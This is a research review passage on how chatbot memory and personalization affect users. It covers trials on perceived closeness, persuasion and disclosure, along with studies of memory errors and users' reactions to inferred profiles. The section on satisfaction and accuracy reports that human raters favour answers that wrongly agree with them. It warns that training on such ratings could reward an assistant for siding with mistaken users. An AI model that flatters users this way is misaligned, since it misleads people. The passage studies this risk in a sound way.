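*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Google DeepMind of how personalization affects users. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information from earlier days. Another group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

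How useful, competent and close to them people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Without the group whose chatbot forgot everything, the researchers might have credited memory with changes that came from familiarity. The two kinds of personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also chose the topics, and memory may be more useful when people bring their own problems.

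Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial by Kirk and co-workers with a similar result. Access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, but it led them to see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool. In a later study by Kirk and co-workers, people preferred models trained on user preference data to both unpersonalized models and models that received information about the user in the prompt, which is how assistant memory usually works.

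Evidence that personalization makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Matz and colleagues found that messages were significantly more persuasive when ChatGPT tailored them to people's personality or politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to the individual had only a small effect compared with changing the model or its training.

None of these trials involved research. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to compare a personalized research assistant with an unpersonalized one over months of use. There is also no good evidence on whether memory saves researchers time or makes their reports more accurate. The computer scientists who tried MyScholarQA were satisfied with most of what it produced, but that does not show how they would have rated a generic report.

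A short trial can compare performance as well as opinions. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people answered two timed sets of certification questions, one with an assistant adapted to their expertise and one with a standard assistant, in an order decided by coin toss. They rated their workload and how helpful, clear and relevant the answers were. This design suits a ten-minute exam, but it is less suited to studying an assistant's memory, because the memory and any mistakes in it take much longer to build up.

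### Satisfaction and accuracy

Trials that measure only satisfaction could miss a harm, because people sometimes prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, measured this in three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by people comparing answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by paid workers who imagined that they had written the request. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. For each collection, the researchers calculated

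agreement gap = how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable − how often it was the less agreeable

In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap also depended on whether the user was right:

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
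|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Preferring agreement is harmless when the user's facts are valid, because the agreeable answer is also correct. In Chatbot Arena, however, users favored agreement even more strongly, by 23.4 points, when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment showed a slight preference for the less agreeable answer in such cases, so people do not always prefer agreement. The choices did not involve memory, and a language model graded the agreement. Still, a company that uses ratings like those in Chatbot Arena to improve its assistant's memory could end up rewarding the assistant for siding with users who are wrong.

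A small field study of a shared memory shows another way satisfaction can differ from accuracy. *SEAM* (2026) describes a system that links posts by members of a local community to related memories. Of the 27 ratings that members chose to leave, 23 were positive. Members mentioned relevant memories in eight of the positive ratings, clear connections in six, and a correct answer in only two. Only 12 people left ratings, and they probably had stronger feelings than members who did not.

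### Noticing and correcting mistakes

The same members wrote 155 unprompted follow-ups, about a quarter of which corrected the system's memory or added to the original post. The system had, for instance, recorded a pet rat as a cat and recalled a computer keyboard when someone meant a musical one. About two in five follow-ups disputed or checked what the system had produced, counting these corrections and additions along with challenges and questions about how it knew something. The mistakes were easier to spot than those in a private assistant's memory because the system posted its memories in a shared thread.

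Some people would not think to look for such a mistake. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, a substantial group believed that a chatbot remembered things only within one conversation. When a chatbot was stuck on a bad instruction, some started a new chat to clear its memory. This may not work if the assistant keeps memories between chats, and the user may not realize why the problem has come back.

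Users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or role-play, notice stale memories. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user complained that a companion still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another had moved a story forward by two years and improved a character's grades, but the companion went back to treating the character as a poor student. Users also disliked fixed judgments of their personality. One said, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Such a judgment is harder to correct than a date because the assistant can treat new behavior as further evidence for it.

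The ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were more interested than upset when they saw what a model had inferred about them, averaging 4.33 for interested and 1.67 for upset on a five-point scale. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences they rated accurate, but they rated 23 of those 166 (14%) as not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones.

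One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another did not want it to reveal details of unpublished research. Anyone who gives an AI research assistant access to drafts faces the same risk.

Participants wanted to correct or remove inferences that were wrong. One, whose single request the assistant had mistaken for a habit, wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong." When an inference was accurate but private, some were willing to let the system keep it if they could limit who used it and for what. Participants could make these choices because the researchers had shown them the inferences, which people rarely see in ordinary use.
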